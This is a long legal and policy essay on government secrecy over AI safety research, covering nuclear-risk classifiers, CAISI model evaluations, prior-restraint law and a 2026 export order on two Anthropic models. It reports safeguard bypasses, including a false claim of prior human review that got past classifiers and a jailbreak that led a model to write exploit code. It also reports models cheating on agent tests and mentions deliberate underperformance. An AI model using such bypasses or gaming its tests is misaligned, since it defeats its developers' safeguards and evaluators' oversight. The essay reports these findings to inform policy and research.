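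Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a separate AI system that reads conversations and labels them as concerning or benign. The NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so the company tested the classifier on artificial prompts generated from the agency's examples. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 of these prompts. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the expected labels. The company then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

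In this preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the prompts about nuclear weapons and flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2 per cent of its labels were correct. Since its only errors were missed weapons prompts, these figures also reveal roughly what share of the test prompts concerned weapons:

share = (1 − 0.962) / (1 − 0.948) ≈ 0.73

With 300 prompts, about 220 would be on weapons, of which the classifier missed about 11, and about 80 would be benign. Eighty is a small sample for concluding that the classifier raises no false alarms, because a true rate of almost 4 per cent could still produce none. In ordinary use, if one nuclear conversation in a thousand were concerning, a false alarm rate of only 1 per cent would produce about ten wrong flags for every right one. Anthropic does not say whether it calculated its final figures on fresh prompts or on ones it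 had already used to refine the classifier.

The classifier produced false alarms once Anthropic began running it on what Axios, in *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), called a limited amount of Claude's traffic. When events in the Middle East got people talking about nuclear weapons, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's red teamers, who did not know it was running. This is a fair test of whether it works outside the laboratory, although the red teamers used deliberately concerning prompts, which a careful attacker might avoid.

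Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in nuclear safety and the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, doubts that the exercise achieved much. In the institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan*, she calls Anthropic's promise that Claude will not help build a bomb "security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. That argument addresses the danger of leaked secrets, but a capable model might still piece a design together from public sources, much as Morland did. The NNSA's red teaming results would be the best evidence on whether Claude could do this, but neither Khlaaf nor her critics can see them.

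Anthropic shared, or at least promised to share, its approach with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body. The Forum held workshops on AI and the security of civilian nuclear sites during 2025 and found that secrecy was a serious obstacle for developers. Its *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) explained that without realistic information about threats, a company struggles to work out how harm could happen, design a good test and decide what result should count as dangerous. The Forum proposed concentrating on the theft of nuclear material and the sabotage of nuclear plants, which require less knowledge of weapons design, and developing tests that use no sensitive or classified information. Anyone could publish the results of such tests, but the tests might be less realistic because much of the information about how plants protect themselves is also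 secret.

### Whether a model can be Restricted Data

The NNSA tested what Claude would say. Princeton researchers Kylie Zhang and Peter Henderson ask in *AI “Born Secret”?* whether the Atomic Energy Act could apply to the model itself. Starting from the doctrine of born secrecy, they argue that if a model writes instructions for building a nuclear bomb, the output may well communicate Restricted Data, even if the model assembled the instructions from public sources.

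Zhang and Henderson treat open models differently from closed ones. Anyone can download an open model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. If those weights contain nuclear information that the public can retrieve, the model may have been "born secret" when training encoded the information, though perhaps only the weights responsible for that information would be secret. A developer that keeps its weights private can filter what the model says, so only the outputs might be Restricted Data. Zhang and Henderson worry most about open models because nobody can recall the weights after release.

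The argument works best for a model that has memorised a secret document. The weights then resemble an encrypted copy, which nobody can read directly but anyone with the key can decrypt. The argument works less well for a model that can derive a weapon design by reasoning from ordinary physics. Such a model has general knowledge and skill, as a good physicist does, and nobody treats the physicist as Restricted Data. An evaluator who sees only the outputs may be unable to tell which kind of model produced them. Classifying only the responsible weights would also be hard, because models tend to spread what they learn across many weights.

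Zhang and Henderson see a "high chance" of liability even when a model has only synthesised public information. That seems too confident, because it depends on the synthesis theory that the government argued against *The Progressive*. Warren never had to decide whether that theory holds when all the information is public.

The criminal provision applies to someone who has Restricted Data and "communicates, transmits, or discloses" it to another person. A company that uploads open weights plainly transmits them, so the dispute would be over what they contain. This wording is harder to apply to a closed model. The company's computers send an answer to a user, but no employee chose or read it, and the user may have spent hours trying to get the model to give it. No court appears to have decided whether such an automated answer is a communication by the company. The company's legal position would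 presumably be worse if it kept the model running after learning that it gave such answers.

A developer that wants to make a useful product does not intend to injure the United States, so a prosecutor would probably rely on the lesser offence, which requires only "reason to believe" that the disclosure will do so. Zhang and Henderson argue that Warren largely presumed this belief once the government had shown that the article could do harm. They add that AI companies have supplied evidence against themselves by publicly warning of such dangers. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic wrote that it was "substantially closer" to models that pose real risks in cyber attacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

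But a general warning like this is weak evidence. The provision concerns the use of particular data, while Anthropic's forecast covered a whole class of models and several kinds of weapon. Warren was also ruling on a preliminary injunction, which did not require the government to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt. A prosecutor would have a much stronger case if the NNSA had told a developer that its model gave accurate design information and the developer had released the weights anyway. This gives developers an unfortunate incentive not to test their models carefully or publish their worries, because doing so would leave more evidence for a prosecutor.

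Zhang and Henderson acknowledge that the *Progressive* injunction is not binding. It is a better guide to what the government might ask for than to what a court would now grant. The article was short enough for Judge Warren to read and for experts to dispute line by line. A judge ruling on a model's release would have only samples of its possible output, and the parties would probably disagree about whether an ordinary user could get the same answers.

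Under the Energy Department's rule on privately generated data, a company that trained a model with its own money could expect a written decision from the Secretary or Deputy Secretary before officials treated the model's outputs as secret.

Zhang and Henderson want the government to set clear thresholds and tell developers how to test for them. Large companies can talk to officials informally, but small ones have no one to contact. They also think the Act may override state laws on nuclear information, including parts of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that failed in 2024. They question whether restricting information is the right approach if ordinary people will soon have models that can reconstruct nuclear secrets. The Frontier Model Forum's findings support this doubt. Its experts thought that obtaining nuclear material was a greater obstacle for an attacker than obtaining the knowledge,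 and governments can control material more reliably than information.

### How an evaluator could create a secret by asking for it

Born secrecy can restrict what people who test models may do with their own results. Suppose a university researcher with no security clearance asks an open model increasingly precise questions about nuclear weapons design, and the model produces an accurate detail that the government has never declassified. On a literal reading of the Atomic Energy Act, her transcript then contains Restricted Data. She has created it, or at least caused the model to create it, and she may not legally share it with a co-author or the developer.

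She probably cannot tell whether the detail is accurate or still secret, because she would have to compare it with classified information and ask an official. Prosecution is unlikely because, without that knowledge, it would be hard to show that she had reason to believe the data would help a foreign nation. The Energy Department could still ask her to delete the transcript, and the Attorney General could still seek an injunction against her paper.

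Working with the government could leave her less protected. If she did the same test as a contractor for the NNSA, the rule requiring a senior official's signature would not apply, so more junior officials could decide that her transcript was Restricted Data. But she would have colleagues who could recognise a dangerous answer and a legal place to store it, which is a large part of the argument for testing models on nuclear topics inside the government.

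Most alignment researchers can avoid the problem. Someone demonstrating a general jailbreak can replace nuclear weapons with a harmless topic that the model is forbidden to discuss, and someone studying deception rarely needs weapons data. Researchers studying whether a model helps with nuclear weapons cannot avoid the problem, but they can usually publish how often the model refused, provided that they leave out its answers and any official judgement of which ones were correct.

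### The agreements with developers

The NNSA covers one kind of weapon. The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST in late 2023 to address a wider range of dangers. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that the agreements also covered joint research on reducing risks.

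The Trump administration kept the arrangement but changed its emphasis. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced in June 2025 that the institute would become the "pro-innovation, pro-science" Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI later renegotiated the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements to reflect the administration's priorities. The agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026.

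By then CAISI had completed at least 40 evaluations, often of model versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Testing these versions shows what an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards, which the model's refusals would otherwise hide. The results are also more sensitive and less representative of the model the public will use. NIST said that evaluators from across government give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group CAISI convenes on the national security risks of AI.

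Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that the models "will be tested in classified environments". NIST had said only that the agreements support such testing, so some testing may take place in unclassified settings. Testing in a classified setting does not by itself make a result classified. However, CAISI's results easily meet the condition of government ownership or control because the government produces them.

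Outsiders cannot tell what the agreements allow CAISI to publish. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, a news summary from May 2026, reported that the administration had not disclosed the agreements' details. *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (Reuters, 2026) reported that on 11 May the Commerce Department's link to the announcement led to an error message, and later to CAISI's website. The removal hid little, because news organisations had already reported the announcement and it had never included the agreements' terms.

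### What CAISI published and what it kept back

Very few evaluations of unreleased American models led to a public government report. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly published results on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both of which they had tested before release. After that, the public learned about such tests mainly from the companies.

Anthropic gave an unusually specific account of government testers' findings in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. For example, testers found that falsely claiming a human had already reviewed a request could get it past the company's classifiers entirely. Anthropic published this after fixing the weakness, which is roughly how computer security researchers handle software flaws, and other developers could then check their own systems for it. But the decision to publish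 was still Anthropic's, even though the flaw was in its own product.

More recent company documents contain less from the American side. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found that OpenAI's document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute discovered and none from CAISI. Transformer takes this as a sign that the British institute is better at the work. That may be right, but CAISI could also have found weaknesses and asked the companies not to mention them. Readers cannot tell from the documents which explanation is correct.

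CAISI was far more open about Chinese models. It published evaluations of DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and May 2026. Its 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, gives scores with margins of error on nine capability tests. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June. The model refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused in ten tasks that involved developing a working attack on software. CAISI also tried 31 publicly known ways of hijacking the model when it worked as an agent, and none succeeded.

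The same report gives scores for American models, which CAISI tested for comparison with some of their safeguards switched off. One test measures how far a model gets towards a full attack when given a flaw in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2 per cent, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4. Anthropic had at first limited Mythos to selected organisations because of what it could do. CAISI was evidently willing to publish how dangerous an American model was, at least once a version with extra protections was on general release. For some tests, CAISI published the method and scores but not the questions, so other researchers can compare results without attackers learning much.

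CAISI had also reported in late 2025 that American models cheated in its own tests of AI agents. It used a language model to search the logs of past tests and had people check each successful case. In a set of 40 hacking puzzles, GPT-5 found answers on the internet three times and its predecessor o3 did so once. In tests on repairing real software, o3 twice read a newer version of the code to see how a programmer had fixed the fault. On five of 498 tasks, another OpenAI model, o4-mini, passed by making changes that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the software.

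GPT-4o used a cruder method. Asked to disable a server by exploiting a particular flaw, it kept sending random data until the server stopped responding. Failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones, and every model tried at least once to guess an answer in the hacking puzzles. CAISI cautioned that its search could have missed cases. Findings about misbehaviour matter most to alignment researchers, and CAISI published these with the models' names and excerpts from the logs.

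The record only partly supports the conclusion that CAISI exposes foreign models and protects domestic ones, because the Chinese models differ from the unreleased American ones in several ways besides nationality. CAISI can download an open model without an agreement with its developer, so it has no trade secrets to keep. The administration's AI Action Plan, as Khanna (2026) quotes it in a letter to the Commerce Secretary, also directed CAISI to "publish evaluations of frontier models from the People's Republic of China", where appropriate, for censorship and agreement with Communist Party positions. The cheating report named American models that were already public, which suggests that a model's release matters more than its nationality. But one report is weak evidence, and cheating on a benchmark is less damaging to a company than a flaw in its protections against biological weapons.

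The record does not show that anyone classified the missing results. CAISI may have promised the developers confidentiality, or decided that a report on a model nobody could yet use was not worth the effort. It also had a small budget, which ABC News puts at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. The text of the agreements would answer some of these questions, and releasing the clauses that cover publication would reveal nothing about how to attack a model.

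Missing reports from June 2026 onward have a more direct explanation. Administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to pause its public reports while they put Executive Order 14409 into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI was still expected to test models and share the results within government. Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to Cairncross on 26 June, asking him to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" and arguing that its work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products.

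The pause was partial. In July CAISI still published the report on GLM-5.2 and a joint assessment with the British institute of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. The pause also affected what CAISI published about Chinese models. Khanna complained in August that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in those models, and the GLM-5.2 report has no section on either.

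## 2024–2026: Proposals to classify AI research and the free-speech limits on them

Officials could pause CAISI's reports because CAISI works for them. They have no comparable power over papers from universities or companies, and between 2024 and 2026 several authors explored ways to give governments that power. Most wanted to slow the spread of methods for building more powerful models. Few aimed to restrict findings about how models fail, though some of the proposals could cover those findings too.

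### The proposals

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build artificial general intelligence, AI that at least matches people at every kind of mental work. The recommendation covered funding, long-term contracts and priority for supplies, but did not ask Congress to classify research.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI, describe a "US National Project" as one of four paths that governments might take. They count limited proliferation among its advantages but rate the risk of losing control of the AI as high. They also ask which research the project should give its AIs first, once those AIs can automate safety work. If alignment research moved inside such a project, the government would hardly need a new secrecy law to restrict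 it, because officials can already classify information that researchers produce for the government.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider classifying research done outside government as well. Alex Mark was a fellow at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, and Aaron Scher works at MIRI. They compare AI chips to fissile material and advances in algorithms to nuclear science. They worry that published advances would help terrorists, rival countries or anyone reckless enough to build a system that nobody can control. Under their scheme, Congress would authorise certain agencies to classify AI research, and publishing classified research would carry penalties like those for disclosing other classified information.

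A draft treaty goes further. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt on work towards AI much more capable than people. The treaty would cap the computing power used in training, but better algorithms would gradually defeat the cap. By the estimate they cite, the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. They would therefore also restrict research on:

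- better training methods for general-purpose systems;
- training methods that evade monitoring;
- the manufacture of AI chips;
- the design of AI chips.

An international body would sort this research into "controlled" work, which governments would monitor, and "prohibited" work, which nobody could fund, teach or publish.

Scher (2026) returns to the problem of enforcement in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, which lists 28 ways for countries to check that others are obeying such a ban. One would require organisations and researchers whose work came close to the prohibited kind to submit their results to inspectors before publication, and another would require them to register their research plans in advance. Scher cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight leading AI chips to work out around half of the algorithmic innovations in two well-known models. Inspectors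 could not reliably find clusters that small, which helps explain why so many of the 28 methods involve monitoring people and what they write.

### Where safety findings would fall

All these proposals target research that makes AI more capable. The draft treaty restricts only work that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or undermine verification. It exempts specific applications such as medical diagnosis but does not explicitly exempt alignment research. A report that a model lies to its testers would probably fall outside the restrictions, since it would not improve the model or help anyone hide a data centre.

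Some alignment results would be harder to categorize. Researchers developed training from human feedback partly to make models do what people want, but it also made the models much more useful. A better version might count as an improved training method for general-purpose systems. A team might also learn how to make a model deliberately underperform on tests. Alignment researchers need to know this is possible, but one of Scher's 28 methods is to test models for unexplained gains in ability, and a government could use the technique to hide such gains. A paper describing it could then be restricted for endangering verification.

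The treaty's international body could also change the categories as the technology changed, so a researcher might start a project under one definition and finish it under another. Researchers could ask the body where the boundary lay, but this would help less with unexpected results than with planned work. Scher acknowledges that bad actors could use the verification methods to suppress legitimate research, and that well-meaning officials could do damage by writing the restrictions badly. Scher leaves open which research governments should restrict.

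An explicit exemption for alignment research would fit the treaty's purpose, since Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the halt only after the alignment field has had years of success, among other conditions. The exemption would still need a rule for results that improve both safety and capability. Mark and Scher's classification scheme also lacks such a rule. They say it targets discoveries that advance the creation of models, but they do not say what would happen to a safety finding that does this as a side effect.

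### The law of prior restraint

In the United States, any ban on publishing private research would have to comply with the First Amendment. This would also apply to a ban made by treaty, because the Supreme Court has held that treaties cannot override the Constitution. The draft treaty also leaves each country to enact its own penalties.

The leading case is *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). In the 1920s Minnesota let judges close "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspapers as public nuisances, and officials used the law against the *Saturday Press*, a Minneapolis scandal sheet that accused them of protecting gangsters. The Supreme Court struck the law down by five votes to four. Anyone the paper had libelled could still sue, but the state could not silence it in advance. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes allowed for a few exceptions, including one for wartime troop movements, which Judge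 Warren later cited against *The Progressive*.

Forty years later, the Nixon administration asked the courts to stop two newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers. In *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court repeated in a short unsigned opinion that any prior restraint carries a "heavy presumption" against its validity, and held that the government had not overcome it. The Court did not explain what would have been enough, so lawyers have had to piece the rule together from the separate opinions that all nine justices wrote.

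The most influential test comes from Justice Potter Stewart's concurrence in *New York Times Co. v. United States*. Stewart agreed with the government about some of the documents but voted for the newspapers because he could not say that disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Mark and Scher attribute this standard to the Court's unsigned opinion. Only one other justice joined Stewart's concurrence, so the standard has less formal authority than they suggest, but lawyers widely treat it as the working rule.

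Justices Hugo Black and William Douglas thought the First Amendment left no room for such injunctions. They also objected that Congress had not authorised one. Douglas noted that several sections of the Espionage Act, including one on cryptography, expressly covered publishing, while the section the government relied on mentioned only communicating. He added that Congress had rejected a clause that would have let the president prohibit the publication of defence information in an emergency. A government that wanted to stop AI papers would therefore have a stronger case under a statute that named AI research and expressly covered publication, though it would still have to meet the constitutional test.

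The Pentagon Papers were already classified when the *Times* got them. As Mark and Scher point out, their classification did not prevent publication, and the government had to ask a court to stop it. A law that classified certain AI research would likewise not stop anyone who was willing to publish and wait to be sued, although the threat of prosecution would deter many people.

### Mark and Scher's case that classification needs Congress and hard evidence

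Mark and Scher think the First Amendment protects academic research and probably commercial research, though perhaps less strongly. It likely protects training algorithms too, because engineers write them and discuss them with one another. They doubt that it protects a model's weights, which they liken to the machine-readable code that the *Bernstein* panel left out of its ruling. On this view, a paper about how a model misbehaves is much easier to defend than a file of weights.

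Mark and Scher distinguish two kinds of prior restraint. A "classic" restraint forbids publication, for example by statute or court order. An "administrative" restraint is a licensing system. Courts accept such a system more readily if it has clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a judge, and if the government has to justify each refusal. Mark and Scher put licences for releasing models in the administrative group. In their view, classifying independent research would be a classic restraint, which the government could defend only by showing the kind of harm Stewart described.

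A government might try to avoid this by calling its scheme a licence for papers. Mark and Scher discuss a precedent that could help the government, though they apply it only to releasing models. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let Congress forbid Americans to train designated terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, without proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. A court could easily treat a jailbreak paper differently, because that law concerned help given directly to named organisations, whereas a paper is published for everyone, including the people who would fix the flaw.

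Mark and Scher concluded in September 2025 that a restraint on AI research would need hard evidence of danger. They found no clear precedent for a prior restraint based on speculative risks, even existential ones, and nobody had yet demonstrated the destruction that supporters of a restraint feared. The government could now bring stronger evidence, at least about cyber attacks, such as CAISI's July 2026 scores for how far several models got towards a full attack on a web browser.

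Stewart's test concerns the damage that disclosure would do, so evidence that a model is dangerous isn't enough to meet it. Mark and Scher blur this distinction when they write that a scheme's survival may depend on convincing a court that misaligned AI meets the test. Suppose a paper shows that a powerful model deceives its testers. However dangerous the model may be, the paper doesn't make it more so, and may lead the developer to withdraw it. A working jailbreak for the same model is a harder case, because someone could use it the same day. But the developer can often block it, so a judge might doubt that the harm was irreparable. The government's best case would be a method that attackers could apply at once to models anyone can download, since nobody can recall or repair every copy.

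Mark and Scher argue that the executive branch could not set up the scheme alone, even with strong evidence. They rely on the "major questions" doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. They think AI plainly qualifies, since private investment passed $100 billion in 2024. NIST can write standards but cannot enforce them. The Biden administration used the Defense Production Act to support its 2023 order on AI, but Mark and Scher consider the Act a risky basis for restricting publication because it exists mainly to secure supplies for national defence.

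A statute would also have to let the agency act quickly. Ordinary rule-making includes a public comment period, with reviews of up to 90 days before and after it. Mark and Scher say separate approval to collect information from developers takes up to 208 days, though the steps they list add up to 268. Some rules on military or foreign affairs are exempt from the comment period, and Mark and Scher want Congress to grant wider exemptions.

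Mark and Scher call research classification a sound policy but conclude that existing law does not allow it for independent work. Their conclusion is more persuasive because it goes against the policy they favor. However, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark 2025, MIRI), the project's web page, describes constitutional law as outside the team's expertise and calls the analysis "a starting point for future work".

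Their survey of past leaks also shows that secrecy rules work best on people who have a job, a contract or a clearance to lose. Officials often prefer to punish leaks through administrative sanctions because a public trial can confirm a secret or force prosecutors to reveal more of it.

### How signing an agreement changes the result

When Frank Snepp joined the CIA in 1968, he promised to submit anything he wrote about the agency to it before publication. He later served in Vietnam and published a book about the agency's work there without submitting it. The government sued him but conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained no classified information.

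In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), a six-justice majority of the U.S. Supreme Court still ruled against Snepp, holding that he had broken a relationship of trust by skipping the review, whatever the book contained. He had to hand over his earnings, which already included about $60,000 in advances, and submit future writings for review. The government did not have to show that any passage would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. Snepp argued that the agreement was itself a prior restraint, but the majority rejected this in a footnote, reasoning that he had signed voluntarily and that the agreement was a reasonable way to protect intelligence sources.

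In the same footnote, the majority suggested that the CIA could have imposed reasonable restrictions on its employees even without a written promise. The majority held that Snepp had a duty to submit his book, but it explained in another footnote that if he had done so and the two sides had failed to agree on cuts, the CIA would have had to ask a court for an injunction. The government also accepted that Snepp had a right to publish unclassified information.

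Justice John Paul Stevens and two colleagues dissented. Stevens thought the book had not harmed the interest that the agreement protected, because it revealed no secrets. He also found no basis in statute, contract or common law for taking Snepp's profits, and he objected that the Court had decided such a novel question summarily. The Knight First Amendment Institute has similarly criticized the procedure. A researcher waiting to submit to a conference would want to know what material an agency can demand to see, on what grounds it can refuse permission and how quickly it must answer, questions that the Institute says the Court never settled.

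Most people with access to classified information sign a different document, Standard Form 312. They promise never to disclose classified information, marked or unmarked, to anyone not authorized to receive it, and to check with an official before disclosing anything whose status they are unsure of. They do not have to submit everything they write for review. If they break the promise, they can lose their clearance and any money they earned from the disclosure, and the government can seek a court order or prosecute. These duties last for life unless the government releases the signer in writing.

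Another agreement covers intelligence kept in special access compartments. Its signers must submit for government review any manuscript that contains or appears to contain such material, describes activities related to it, or may derive from it. The agency has up to 30 working days to reply. An evaluator who has tested models against intelligence on foreign hacking groups might sign this agreement and then have to submit papers written many years later.

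### Three researchers with the same finding

Suppose three people find the same way of phrasing requests that gets several public models to plan attacks on power stations. The first is an independent academic who paid for an ordinary subscription. The second works under contract to a government agency that ordered the test. The third now works at a university and also used an ordinary subscription, but holds a security clearance and once ran classified tests of the same kind. The table does not cover export rules or private agreements with developers.

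| | Independent researcher | Government contractor | Clearance holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Can officials classify the finding?** | No | Yes, if it meets the executive order's conditions | Only what comes from classified work |
| **Duty before publishing** | None | Report results that seem to need classification, and follow the contract's review terms | Check doubtful points with an official, and submit the paper if a review agreement covers it |
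| **How could the government stop the paper?** | Sue and meet the test for a prior restraint | Classify the result or enforce the contract | Withhold approval for classified passages or sue under the agreement |
| **Main risk to the author** | A lawsuit that the government would probably lose | Loss of the contract, or prosecution for disclosing classified results | Loss of clearance and earnings, or prosecution |

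The one large exception to the independent researcher's freedom is the born-secret rule, which Zhang and Henderson apply to AI. The rule would cover the finding if it included design details for a nuclear weapon.

A contractor's freedom to publish depends heavily on the contract. Courts have sometimes sided with universities against agencies that wanted to approve publications. In 1991, a federal trial judge ruled for Stanford University after the National Institutes of Health insisted on approving preliminary results from an artificial heart contract before publication. That case involved no classified information, and a judge might defer more to an agency that cited national security.

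A researcher with a clearance would have trouble proving where an idea came from. If the earlier classified tests had found the same weakness, publishing it could look like a leak, and an official who asked for cuts might be unable to explain why without confirming the secret. An academic without a clearance could publish the same sentence freely. AI researchers who value their freedom to publish therefore have a reason to do without clearances, as the 1980 study group on cryptography did, although this makes officials' claims of danger harder to check.

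Someone with brokered access may not match any of the three. Snepp was an employee with frequent access to secrets, in a job that the Supreme Court said involved an extremely high degree of trust. A university researcher who tests an unreleased model through CAISI, and sees nothing classified, has a weaker relationship of trust with the government. If the researcher has signed a promise to submit papers for review, a court would probably take it seriously, but *Snepp* does not settle whether the government could claim the same remedies. The main remedy in that case, forfeiting earnings from the publication, would also matter less to the researcher than losing future access, because academic papers seldom earn money and an agency might be able to withdraw access without going to court.

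## June 2026: The export licence order on two Anthropic models

The First Amendment does not guarantee anyone access to an AI model, even if it protects a paper about that model. In June 2026 US officials learned that researchers had found a way around the safeguards on a new Anthropic model. The Commerce Department responded by requiring a licence for any foreign person to access that model or its less restricted version.

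### From release to suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. The company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 went on general release with strong safeguards, including classifiers that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. According to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026), the company had warned that Fable 5 "could be misused to cause serious damage" without its safeguards.

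On Friday 12 June, at 5.21 pm Eastern Time, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. It required Anthropic to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted by News Times. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

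The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Americans could still legally use the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, remained available.

### How the order ended

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. Three days later, four members of Congress sent Lutnick twelve questions, reproduced in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). The members asked what evidence the department had, whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to restore access.

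Lutnick partly relaxed the order on 26 June. He exempted more than 100 named American institutions from needing a licence for Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The exemption also covered those institutions' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Lutnick did not mention Fable 5. He called the institutions "trusted partners", a term that Executive Order 14409 also uses, but he was acting under the export rules.

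On 30 June the department lifted the order on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that the department cited a new assessment of the risk that the models would be diverted, along with commitments from Anthropic. The department reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if the company broke those commitments or circumstances changed.

Anthropic published four undertakings, some of which continued work it was already doing with the government:

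- It would give government evaluators early access to models that materially advanced capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on them.
- It would quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, notify officials, and let them test any new safeguards. It would also show them its threat intelligence reports before publication.
- It would provide staff and computing power for joint research.
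- It would work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary security and evaluation standard.

The promise to show officials threat intelligence reports in advance resembles prepublication review. Anthropic did not say the government would have a right to edit or block a report, but a company that knows the department can reimpose a licence requirement has a strong reason to take officials' objections seriously.

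### A licence requirement for one company

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main statute authorising the Commerce Department's controls on civilian technology with military uses. Under the department's regulations, officials can privately notify a company, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without a published rule or a period for public comment.

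The department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) adds that the chip designer Nvidia received some as recently as 2025. Those letters concerned particular products and customers, whereas the letter to Anthropic covered every foreign person.

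Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions that Lutnick cited. One, in the 2018 Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, lets officials require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

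Lawyers doubted that either provision covered the use of a model on a company's own servers. Under the regulations, technology has to be needed for some other item, and Lutnick did not name one. A Biden administration rule of January 2025 would have controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025. In any case, customers who used Fable 5 never received its weights.

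Lawyers also questioned whether answering a foreign user's prompt is an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised that remote access to software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought the department lacked this power.

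Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how the government might reply. Officials could argue that access eventually gives the technology away, because foreign developers can send a model huge numbers of questions and train their own models on the answers, a practice called distillation. But the rule on deemed exports excludes machine-readable code, even though programmers can also reconstruct source code from it, with difficulty.

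The government has a better argument if it focuses on what the model writes. Rozenshtein (2026) suggests in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that some answers could count as technology, for example if they contained information needed to use controlled hacking software. The user plainly receives the answer, so this argument avoids the question of whether access alone is an export. But it would not easily justify Lutnick's order, which restricted the models and not particular answers. Officials would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to keep the dangerous answers from foreign users.

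The order's breadth was another problem. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some reason to worry about foreign military intelligence. But the provision covers specific countries, while the order applied equally to a nurse in Canada and an intelligence officer in China. The members of Congress also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires before it identifies an emerging technology.

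No court ruled on these questions. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No ruling therefore bars the department from sending a similar letter to another developer.

### The finding behind the order

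Anthropic says the order came after the government learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. The researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards and led it to identify several software vulnerabilities. For one of them, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit it.

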